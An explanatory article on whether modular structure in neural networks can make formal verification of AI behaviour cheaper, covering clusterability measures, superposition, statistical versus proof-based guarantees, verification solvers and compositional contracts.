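# Modular structure in neural networks and the verification of AI behaviour

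## What modules and verification mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Nobody writes out the steps a trained network uses to recognise a face or continue a sentence. Some researchers try to recover those steps by looking inside trained networks for parts with recognisable functions. Others work on verification, which means showing that a network meets an exact requirement on every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. Both groups hope that a network made of separable, understandable parts would be easier to check, and so easier to regulate and to align with human values.

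### Weights without labels

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of zero, inputs of 1 and 0.5 give 1.5, while inputs of 0 and 1 give −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same inputs, and a network stacks layers so that the outputs of one, called its activations, become the inputs of the next. Without the nonlinear function, each output of the network would just be a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant, however many layers it had.

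Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the scores determine which token comes next.

Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error on the examples. No step attaches a meaning to a weight or reserves a group of neurons for a task. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process, not the capabilities it produces. The components of a trained network do take on specialised roles, but Kästner and Crook add in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that programmers do not usually anticipate these roles. The file of weights specifies all the arithmetic but does not indicate what any of it is for.

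### Clusters and modules

The easiest structure to look for is a pattern in the connections. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph in which each neuron is a point and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a link. A cluster is a group of neurons joined more strongly to each other than to the rest. Clusterability is how well a network's neurons divide into clusters with weak links between them, and Filan and colleagues measure it with a quantity called the normalised cut:

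$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of all links attached to its neurons. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of link strength that crosses a boundary, so a low value means the groups are well separated. The calculation uses neither data nor the network's activations.

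A module is a part of a network that does an identifiable job and depends little on the other parts. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) takes its definition from neuroscience, where a system counts as modular if particular functions very consistently use only one part of it. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) describe an ideal case in which each sub-task is necessary to the overall task, only one group of neurons performs it, and that group performs nothing else. In that case, removing the group should damage performance and its neurons should respond to the same sort of input, though neither can be inferred from the wiring alone.

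Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, give a small example of clusters that are not modules. Their network has two groups of 100 neurons, densely connected within each group and sparsely connected between them. Each group receives its own handwritten digit. The network must return one group's digit if both digits are odd or both are even, and the other group's digit otherwise. One simple solution is for each group to recognise its own digit and send the other group a single bit indicating whether it is odd or even.

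Béna and Goodman measure how clustered the wiring is with a modularity score, Q, which runs from 0 to 0.5 for two equal groups. At Q = 0.35, where about 18% of the possible links between the groups are present, the network is still strongly clustered, but the groups showed little or no specialisation in their own digits. In one test, they froze the trained network and retrained only a narrow final readout to see which digit it could identify from each group's activity. Specialisation in this test began to rise only above Q = 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the possible cross-links left. Although this is only one toy task, it is enough to show that clusters do not guarantee modules. Filan and colleagues took the clusters they found only as "giving hope that networks are also in some sense modular".

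### Features, superposition and circuits

Neurons may also be the wrong units to group. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, do too. Many researchers therefore work with features instead. A feature is a direction or pattern in a network's activations that represents something a person can name.

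A network can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. For example, two neurons can represent three features. The neurons' joint activations are points on a plane, and the three features can lie along directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose later layers read each feature by measuring how far the point lies along its direction, with a ReLU setting negative readings to 0. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which become 0. When two features are active at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. So the scheme works well as long as few features are active at once. But the features can't be assigned to individual neurons, because each neuron helps represent at least two of the three.

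A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a second network trained to rewrite the original network's activations using a few features from a large dictionary, which can have many more entries than the original network has neurons. The rewriting loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023, with versions rewritten using a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The field also lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature, which is a problem for anyone who wants to prove theorems about features.

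A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce one behaviour. Hod and colleagues mention one that earlier researchers found by hand in an image classifier, where neurons that detect parts of cars feed into neurons that detect whole cars. Unlike a module, a circuit need not be separate from the rest of the network, and two circuits can share most of their neurons.

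### Four grades of assurance

Suppose a language model must never output a certain token. That requirement is a specification, an exact statement of the behaviour that is required or forbidden. Suppose also that the model always chooses the token with the highest score, so that it could meet this specification. Many deployed models instead draw the next token at random according to the tokens' probabilities. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues observe in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) that the chance of a harmful output is then rarely exactly zero.

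Testing on samples gives the lowest grade of assurance. If engineers run the model on 520 prompts, for example, and the token does not appear, they have learned only how the model behaves on those 520 prompts. The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) stresses that test sets typically miss some of the inputs a system meets in use, especially those designed to make it fail.

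With an assumption about where the prompts came from, the same test can support a statistical bound on the failure rate. (A bound is a proved limit on a quantity.) The assumption is that the prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write the quantity of interest as

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[M(x)=t],$$

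the probability that model $M$ outputs token $t$ on a prompt drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. If this probability were $p$, then $n$ prompts in a row would pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving gives a limit of about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 520 clean prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark of harmful requests, the limit is 0.57%, a case that Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines at length. Certifying a rate of one in a billion takes about three billion clean runs, by the arithmetic in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026).

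Clean results are weak evidence about rare failures. Kaur calculates that 520 clean results shift the odds between failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 by a factor of only 0.77. The limit on the failure rate also depends on the formula used. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that is safe but conservative. For the same 520 clean prompts, it gives a limit of about 5.4%, more than nine times looser. A bound too loose to be informative, such as a failure rate of at most 100%, is called vacuous.

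The more serious weakness is that specifications of this kind explicitly depend on a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. *Lumos* (2025) gives the example of a response being safe with probability at least 0.99 over a stated distribution of harm-eliciting prompts. Wu and Hilton point out that inputs which are very rare under one distribution can be much more common under another, particularly when an adversary chooses it. Even if a model fails on only one in a billion random prompts, an attacker who finds one of the failing prompts can use it every time.

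A proof over a stated domain doesn't depend on chance. The domain is the set of inputs the claim covers, for example every prompt of exactly ten tokens. Wu and Hilton's small test models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so there are about 7 × 10<sup>46</sup> such prompts. That is far too many to run, so a proof has to cover many inputs at once. For example, the neuron described earlier, with weights 2 and −1, can output only values from 0 to 2 when both its inputs lie between 0 and 1, and this one bound covers infinitely many inputs. Bounds like this, carried through every layer, can show that the forbidden token's score always stays below some other token's. Programs called solvers automate the work by searching a network's equations for an input that breaks the specification. If a complete search finds none, then none exists in the domain, and the result needs no confidence level, though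 it doesn't apply to inputs outside the domain, such as prompts of eleven tokens.

Proof and sampling can be combined. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* analyses a scheme in which a proof rules out failure on most of the domain, and an input falls in the remainder with probability $w$. The overall failure rate therefore cannot exceed $w$, and if $w$ is already below one in a billion, no sampling is necessary.

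The highest grade of verification is a proof that covers every input the system will meet. For the forbidden token, we can specify those inputs, which are all the token sequences the model can accept. The number of sequences of 1,000 tokens has more than 4,600 digits. For most systems, we don't even have a description of the inputs. Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, an image model that would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A correct proof about all photographs of unlabelled apples would have missed this error, because nobody had thought to include labelled ones.

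### The comparison with software

Programmers manage large programs by dividing them into parts with interfaces and contracts. An interface fixes what may pass into and out of a part. A contract specifies what the part will do if certain conditions are met. For instance, a sorting routine's contract might be that if it receives a list of numbers, it will return the same numbers in order. A search routine that needs an ordered list can depend on this contract, so a proof about the search doesn't need to cover how the sorter works. The programming language helps by preventing the search from reading the sorter's private working values.

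Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a neural network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. They note that the same steps apply to an engine or a piece of software. But the source code of well-organised software already divides it into parts. For a neural network, researchers have to propose the division themselves and write the contracts afterwards. They then have to show that nothing important bypasses the interfaces, because nothing in training prevents it.

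How much connection between modules counts as "important" depends on the proof. Suppose part A of a network provably outputs a number between −1 and 1, and for any such number, part B provably keeps the forbidden token's score at least 0.2 below the winning score. If A is B's only source of input, the two proofs together guarantee that the token never appears. But if B also has 100 weak links from elsewhere in the network, each able to raise the forbidden token's score by 0.01 relative to the winning score, together they can raise it by 1. That is five times the margin, so the guarantee no longer holds. A and B might still look well separated by a measure like the n-cut.

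The idea that weakly linked parts of a system can be studied separately is much older than modern neural networks. In 1962 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, called such systems nearly decomposable. His example was a building perfectly insulated from the outside, with walls that insulate well between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Within hours the cubicles in a room reach nearly the same temperature, while differences between rooms last for days. Over short periods each room behaves almost independently of the others, and over long periods it depends only on their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough.

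Simon thought that many natural and social systems had this form. He also allowed that people may see it everywhere partly because they cannot understand systems without it, and this caution applies when a search for clusters succeeds. Verification faces a further difficulty because a network can amplify small disturbances, whereas heat flow smooths them out. A single input on which the effects of the weak links all add up in the same direction is enough to disprove a claim that the network never does something.

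### From structure to safety

An argument that starts from modular structure and ends with a safe system has five links, and different kinds of evidence test different ones.

1. Researchers find structure. Measurements of ordinary trained networks test whether it is there to find, and training experiments test whether developers can put it there.
2. The structure is faithful, meaning that it matches what the full network computes. Béna and Goodman's clustered network fails here if anyone reads its clusters as modules. The usual test is to intervene on a part and see whether behaviour changes as the description predicts. Estimates of behaviour calculated from the weights provide another, since a wrong account of the mechanism should tend to give wrong numbers. Räuker and colleagues insist that interpretations are hypotheses, valid only for the kind of data on which someone has tested them.
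3. Someone proves a property of each part. Solver checks and proofs about small models belong here.
4. The properties of the parts combine into a property of the whole. Theory can state the conditions, and proofs about complete small models show whether a useful bound survives. It may not. If each of 1,000 parts fails on at most 0.1% of inputs, simply adding the rates gives a bound of 100% for the whole, which is vacuous.
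5. The property captures what people want. Audits and regulatory practice bear on this link, as do arguments about how far anyone can specify human values.

A programmer can add one line of code that removes a token from the model's choices, and then prove that the token never appears without knowing how the network works inside. This proof doesn't rule out the word itself, because the model may still spell it out from smaller tokens.

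Some uses need only part of this chain. A solver that can handle a whole network at once doesn't need modules, and structure helps only if it reduces the computation needed for the proof. An engineer looking for the cause of a known fault may need only a faithful description of the part responsible.

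## Why separate parts could make proofs cheaper

In theory, verifying a network module by module should take far less time than verifying it whole, because a solver's work grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. This reasoning is sound when the modules are independent. If they are only nearly independent, small errors at the boundaries between them can grow until the final guarantee is useless.

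### The problem a solver has to settle

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, state the verification problem in one line. Given a network $F$, a domain $\mathcal{X}$ and a property $P$, decide whether

$$\forall z\in\mathcal{X},\; P(F,z).$$

For an image classifier, $\mathcal{X}$ might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel value, and $P$ might require that the label stays the same. An input in $\mathcal{X}$ that breaks $P$ is a counterexample. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it once, but it is hard to prove that none exists.

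This problem is NP-hard, which means that a method for solving every case quickly would also quickly solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has a fast method. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of yes/no variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". A network with one hidden layer can represent such a puzzle. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For the clause above, a neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 for the other seven yes/no combinations. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so with yes/no inputs it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. To rule out inputs like 0.5, a second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, which is zero only when every x is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes the first output 1 and the second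 0 exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many actual cases are easier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The benchmarks include 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four of the tools solved all 100 cases.

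### Bounds and branches

A ReLU neuron is active on an input if its weighted sum is positive, and inactive otherwise. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) use these states to write a whole network as logical constraints in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. Once the state of every neuron is known, the network is a linear function, and finding its highest value is easy. Many neurons keep the same state throughout a small domain. The difficulty comes from the rest, because $k$ of them allow up to $2^k$ combinations of states.

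The tool that won the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, avoids listing these combinations where it can. A network with one input, two ReLU neurons and one output is enough to show how:

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)-2\,\text{ReLU}(x-0.5),\qquad -1\le x\le 1.$$

Its graph is flat at zero, rises to a peak of 0.5 at $x=0.5$, and falls back to zero. Suppose the specification is that $y$ never exceeds 0.6. Both neurons are undecided, since each sum can be positive or negative.

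The crudest way to bound $y$ is to bound each neuron separately. ReLU(x) is at most 1 and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least 0, so $y$ is at most 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because it ignores that both neurons have the same input $x$.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of $x$. If a neuron's sum $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then ReLU(z) lies below the straight line $u(z-l)/(u-l)$ and above the line $\alpha z$, for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In the example this gives

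$$y\le\frac{x+1}{2}-2\alpha(x-0.5).$$

Every choice of $\alpha$ gives a valid bound, but some are much better than others. With $\alpha=1$ the bound is 3, with $\alpha=0$ it is 1, and with $\alpha=0.25$ it is 0.75. The α in the tool's name refers to adjusting this value, which the program does by gradient ascent. In a deep network, it does this for thousands of neurons at once.

Since 0.75 is still above 0.6, the program branches. It picks an undecided neuron, here ReLU(x), and treats its two states as separate problems. If $x\le 0$, both neurons are inactive and $y=0$. If $x\ge 0$, the neuron outputs $x$ and the bound becomes $x-2\alpha(x-0.5)$, which is 0.5 for $\alpha=0.5$. Both results are below 0.6, so the proof is complete. Two undecided neurons have four possible combinations of states, but the search needed only two branches.

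In a deep network, the condition that defines a branch usually concerns a neuron in a middle layer. The program adds this condition to the bound with an adjustable multiplier, β, so it can keep propagating bounds on a graphics processor (GPU) instead of solving a separate optimisation problem for each branch. It then splits any unsettled branches again. The search ends when the program finds a proof or a counterexample or, quite often, when it runs out of time.

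### What solvers could handle in 2026

The main track of the competition had 3,373 instances, each a network with a specification and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues credit α,β-CROWN with solving 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the tool proved all 18 of its specifications. These specifications covered image changes ranging from a single pixel to small changes across the whole image.

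The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, though. Two small vision transformers, image models built on the same attention mechanism as language models, had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 specifications within the limit of 100 seconds per instance. These specifications were harder than average because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that simple bounds could certify. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But the designers had also removed most images with known counterexamples, so false proofs might have gone unnoticed, and ACT was penalised for ten answers on other benchmarks.

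More time doesn't always help. One participant ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 specifications for image classifiers trained to be robust, allowing 1,000 seconds for each. 2,994 runs ended without an answer, including 14% of the runs for one of the six networks.

Most of these domains are small neighbourhoods of particular inputs. Some proofs cover a whole input space, such as those for controllers that take two to six numbers describing a physical system, but those networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The domains that matter for a general-purpose language model are much larger, and proofs that need less computation would be most useful there.

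### Two small searches instead of one

Suppose that bound propagation leaves 40 ReLU neurons undecided. In the worst case, the solver must check $2^{40}$ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. If the neurons form two groups of 20 that have no links between them and share no inputs, the state of one group doesn't affect the other, so the solver can check each group separately. That leaves $2\times2^{20}$ combinations, about 2.1 million. At a million combinations a second, checking them takes about two seconds instead of nearly 13 days.

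The specification has to split as well. If the sum of the two groups' outputs must stay below 10, the solver can find the maximum of each group and add them. Because the groups have separate inputs, some input reaches both maxima at once, so this sum is the exact maximum of the total.

These are worst-case figures. A solver that prunes well may never come near $2^{40}$ branches, and splitting the network then saves less work. Still, splitting reduces work in a different way from ordinary software improvements. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou et al., 2025) cut the number of sub-problems by 96% on some instances, a factor of 25, but five extra undecided neurons would cancel that in the worst case. Dividing 40 neurons into two independent halves is equivalent to removing 19 of them.

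Researchers have also proved that structure can change how hard a task is. Refaeli and colleagues study the search for the smallest set of input features that guarantees a network's prediction, whatever values the remaining features take within a stated range. For unrestricted networks, this can require exponentially many calls to a solver. Earlier work had shown that the number of calls grows only in proportion to the number of features for a neural additive model, which passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results. Refaeli and colleagues showed that if each small network can take several features as input, even up to a fixed limit, the worst case is again as hard as for unrestricted networks. Small parts are therefore not enough by themselves, but the problem becomes manageable again if the groups of features overlap sparsely. These models are additive by design,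 so nobody had to find the parts in a network that training had tangled together.

A solver also has to be able to exploit the structure, and current tools are often not built to do so. One of the competition's benchmarks comes from databases, where a "learned index" predicts where a record is stored. The original system was a tree of small networks, with the first choosing which one to use next. Solvers supported this switching step poorly or not at all, so the benchmark instead uses one larger network, without modules, trained to replace the whole tree.

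### When the parts leak

The modules in a trained network are unlikely to be perfectly separate. It is more realistic to hope that a simplified description, which ignores the weak links between them, is nearly right at every layer. We would still need to know what happens to the small errors.

Let $a_l=f_l(a_{l-1})$ be the real activations after layer $l$, and let $\hat a_l=g_l(\hat a_{l-1})$ be the activations according to the simplified description. The distance between them can't be more than the sum of two distances:

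$$\|a_l-\hat a_l\|\le\|f_l(a_{l-1})-f_l(\hat a_{l-1})\|+\|f_l(\hat a_{l-1})-g_l(\hat a_{l-1})\|.$$

The first term on the right is the old error after it has passed through the real layer. If the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most $K$ (its Lipschitz constant), this term is at most $K$ times the previous error. The other term is the new error made by simplifying this layer. Call its limit $h$. A bound $e(l)$ on the total error is then

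$$e(l)=K\,e(l-1)+h.$$

Starting from $e(0)=0$, this adds up to $h(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{L-1})$ after $L$ layers. For $h=0.01$ the results are:

| Stretching factor K | Error bound after 10 layers | Error bound after 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10.23 | 10,485.75 |

So whether a small leak invalidates the proof depends on $K$. Suppose the forbidden token's score is always at least 0.2 below the winning token's in the simplified description. The proof still holds if the leak can shift the difference by at most 0.1, but it fails if the shift can be as large as 10.23. To get back to 0.1 with ten layers and $K=2$, the description of each layer would have to be about a hundred times more accurate.

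Differences shrink in Herbert Simon's insulated building, so it belongs in the top row of the table, but ordinary training doesn't force a network's layers to shrink differences. Many networks also add each layer's result to its input. The easily provable limit on $K$ is then 1 plus the stretching factor of the layer's own computation. This limit is above 1 unless that computation ignores its input.

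The recursion gives an upper limit, and the actual errors may be far smaller because they can cancel or shrink as they pass through the network. A modular description can therefore pass every test on sampled inputs and still be useless for a proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a recursion of this kind to turn a dictionary of features into a proof, but the bounds for the full model are vacuous. Calculating $K$ only over the stated domain can help, as can describing the network in fewer, larger steps, though larger steps save less work.

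### Contracts between parts

A proof can also allow for the leak between modules. A module's contract might be that its output stays below 3 as long as the signals from other modules stay between −0.01 and 0.01. Someone then has to prove that those signals stay within that range.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives the simplest rule for this style of argument, known as assume-guarantee reasoning. If it can be shown that component $M_1$ has property $P$ whenever assumption $A$ holds, and that component $M_2$ makes $A$ hold, then the combined system has property $P$. The main difficulty is finding a suitable $A$. For example, $M_1$ may be provably safe for inputs between −1 and 1, while the best available bound on $M_2$'s output is −1.2 to 1.2. The proof then fails, even if the system is safe. A tighter bound on $M_2$ or a proof that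 $M_1$ tolerates a wider range could fix this, but either may take a lot of extra branching.

Duong, Shriver and colleagues, in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, automate this search for assumptions. Their framework, CoVeNN, divides a network's verification into sub-problems, passes each to an existing solver, and refines the assumptions that connect them. Their main aim is to reduce memory use, because networks are growing faster than the memory of the GPUs that solvers depend on. Dividing a network can reduce memory use even if the pieces are not modules in any interesting sense.

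Contracts are easiest to write where engineers have already defined the boundaries between parts, as when a neural network is a single part with known inputs and outputs. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) derives a specification for such a network from a safety requirement for the whole physical system. A solver checks the network against that specification, and a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs written by people, handles the reasoning about everything else.

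Simple contracts also lose information. In an example from Refaeli and colleagues, two components receive the same feature, which is either 0 or 1. When it is 0, the first component outputs −2 and the second outputs 3, and when it is 1, these outputs are swapped. The total is always 1, so it is always positive. But a simple contract for each component guarantees only that its output is at least −2. Together, the contracts prove only that the total is at least −4, because they omit the fact that both components receive the same feature. A richer contract could state the output for each value of the feature, which is easy here. If the parts share hundreds of signals, however, a contract that covers all the combinations could take as much computation as checking the whole network.

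Properties that compare the outputs of several parts are especially hard to prove from each part's range alone. Suppose one part computes the forbidden token's score, which ranges from 0 to 5, and another computes a permitted token's score, which is always 3 higher. The forbidden token never wins, but the ranges alone don't prove this, because 0 to 5 overlaps with 3 to 8. Checking monotonicity, the requirement that a larger input never gives a smaller output, means comparing two runs of the same network. A solver can do this by placing two copies side by side, but that can double the number of undecided neurons in the search. By contrast, a requirement that every part stay within its own limits can be checked one part at a time.

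### Finding the parts can itself be hard

So far we have taken the division into parts as given. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask how hard it is to find useful parts in a network that is already trained. They study multilayer perceptrons, plain stacks of layers like those described earlier, which also form a large part of most language models. Their basic problem is to find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that, when run alone, gives the same output as the full network.

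| Task | On one given input | On every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of at most u neurons that reproduces the output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a circuit that reproduces the output, and one neuron it can't do without | Fast | Unknown |

NP-complete problems are NP-hard, but a computer can check a proposed answer quickly. The class Σ₂ᵖ is probably harder still, because its problems have the form "is there a circuit such that for every input the outputs match?" Checking even one candidate circuit is a verification problem of the kind α,β-CROWN is used for, and there are exponentially many candidates. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the difficulty remains even in shallow networks and that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number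 of neurons of the smallest.

The task in the last row is easy because the full network gives the right output and, except in trivial cases, an empty one doesn't. So if you delete neurons one at a time, some deletion must be the first to break the behaviour. The neurons left just before that deletion form a working circuit, which needs the deleted neuron but may also contain any number of others that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues think a popular automated method, which deletes components one by one as long as the behaviour hardly changes, finds roughly this kind of circuit. That would explain why its circuits often match the network on the test inputs but fail elsewhere or turn out larger than necessary.

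A worst-case theorem doesn't settle what is practical. Verification is NP-hard too, and solvers still handled 94% of the competition's instances. Searches that concern one input can be translated into satisfiability problems like 3-SAT, for which good software exists. Trained networks might also have some regularity that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far points against it.

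A proof's validity doesn't depend on how researchers found the parts. They can use an unreliable method to guess how a network divides into parts, then check the guess with a solver. A bad guess wastes computing time but doesn't produce a false guarantee. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds provable guarantees to automated circuit discovery. Developers who set the division before training can skip the search, but they still have to check what each part learned to do.

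## Structure found in networks after ordinary training

Ordinary training usually leaves a network slightly more clustered than expected by chance, but the clusters are far from separate. Researchers have found clearer structure by looking at directions in a network's activations, or at pieces of its weights, instead of at groups of neurons. That structure is harder to use in a proof and can often be described in more than one way.

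### From weights to clusters

Filan and colleagues build graphs from a network's weights. Each point in these graphs is normally a neuron, but in a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, each point is a channel, the output of one filter.

They score a division into groups by its normalised cut, or n-cut. Suppose two groups each have internal links of total strength 10, and a link of strength 1 joins them. A group's volume counts each internal link twice, once for each end, so it is 10 + 10 + 1 = 21. The n-cut divides the strength of the links leaving each group by that group's volume and adds the results, which gives 1/21 + 1/21, or about 0.095. If the link between the groups has strength 10, each volume is 30 and the n-cut rises to about 0.67. A division into $k$ equal groups that ignores the links scores about $k-1$, because a fraction $1-1/k$ of each group's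 link strength leaves the group.

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so Filan and colleagues use an approximate method, spectral clustering:

1. Write the link strengths in a matrix $A$, and put each neuron's total link strength on the diagonal of a matrix $D$.
2. Compute the normalised Laplacian, $D^{-1}(D-A)$.
3. Find its $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales.) Each eigenvector gives every neuron one number, and strongly linked neurons get similar numbers.
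4. Treat each neuron's $k$ numbers as coordinates, and group neurons that lie close together.

For example, take four neurons in a row, joined by links of strength 10, 1 and 10. The first eigenvector gives every neuron the same number, so it can't be used to divide them. The second gives them 1, 0.91, −0.91 and −1, which separates the first two neurons from the last two. If the middle link also has strength 10, the numbers are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, and the division is much less clear.

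Some sets of weights are easy to divide however they are arranged, so a low n-cut doesn't show that training organised the network. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, usually 50 times, and clustered every shuffled copy as a baseline. In earlier work, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018) grouped neurons with similar patterns of connections, and Watanabe later grouped them by the statistics of their activations. These studies linked modularity to performance on new data, but did not compare trained networks with untrained or shuffled ones.

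### More clustered than chance, but only slightly

Filan and colleagues trained plain networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. Some runs used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and some ended with pruning, which removed 90% of the weights. Each of the 40 networks was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled copies. Six large image classifiers, trained by other researchers on a standard collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, were each more clusterable than their shuffled copies in at least 99% of comparisons.

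There were many exceptions. None of 20 plain networks trained with L1, a common penalty on large weights, was more modular than all its shuffled versions, and only seven of 20 trained with L2, another common penalty, were. None of 40 small convolutional networks met this standard after pruning. Of 50 mid-sized VGG image classifiers, ten did, all of them trained with dropout.

Even where the difference is statistically clear, it is often small. The table gives the rough share of link strength that crosses between clusters (the n-cut divided by 12, the number of clusters that Filan and colleagues used):

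| Network | Trained | Average shuffled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, digits, dropout and pruning | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Small convolutional network, digits, pruning | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| VGG, small photographs, dropout and pruning | 52.8% | 66.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 24.2% | 24.5% |

The low figures for the last two networks have little to do with what they learned, since shuffling their weights barely changes the result. Filan and colleagues attribute Inception-V3's score to its architecture, which its designers built from modules. The result also depends on the number of clusters. When they divided 40 pruned plain networks into only two clusters, none was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled copies. This is plausibly because any layered network can be split into early and late layers by cutting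 relatively few connections, and shuffling weights within layers doesn't change that.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, describe the clusters in ordinary networks as "highly enmeshed". They score one layer at a time, so a division into early and late layers can't help. Their measure is the share of squared weight that stays within clusters:

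$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\text{ in the same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

With $k$ clusters, a random grouping scores about $1/k$. An image classifier divided into two clusters scored 0.6, against 0.5 by chance. Pythia-70m, a small language model, also scored 0.60 with two clusters, but it scored 0.24 with four (chance is 0.25) and 0.12 with eight (chance is 0.125).

This is consistent with the findings of Filan and colleagues, who asked whether trained networks are more clustered than shuffled ones. Golechha and colleagues asked whether the clusters are separate enough to study in isolation. A network can pass the first test and fail the second, as the plain network in the table does. The second test matters more for verification because a contract has to cover everything that passes between modules. In these networks, between a quarter and nine-tenths of the link strength crosses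 between clusters. Developers can greatly reduce this share by training for clusterability.

### Whether the clusters have jobs

Clusterability seems to come from learning. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks failed to learn, and their clusterability before pruning stayed at its initial level. When they cut the set to 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised it and were more clusterable than their shuffled copies. These networks were about as clusterable as those trained on real images. Random labels have no sub-tasks for a cluster to perform, so this is also evidence that clusters can form without performing meaningful sub-tasks.

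Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They placed two digits side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum, so that processing each half separately would be useful. Before pruning, all five of these networks beat all their shuffles, compared with two of five when both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it.

Hod and colleagues tested the function of clusters more directly. They split each cluster by layer, switched off the neurons in each piece, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from switching off 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. An unusually large number of clusters were important. On average, switching off a cluster did more damage than switching off a random group in VGG-16, but slightly less in ResNet-18.

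They also generated images that excited all the neurons in a cluster as strongly as possible. They could usually excite a cluster more strongly than a random group of neurons, which suggests that a cluster's neurons respond to related features. But the clusters didn't specialise in particular classes, such as cats or ships. Removing a cluster often affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group. These tests can pick out clusters worth studying, but they don't identify what a cluster does, which a contract would have to state.

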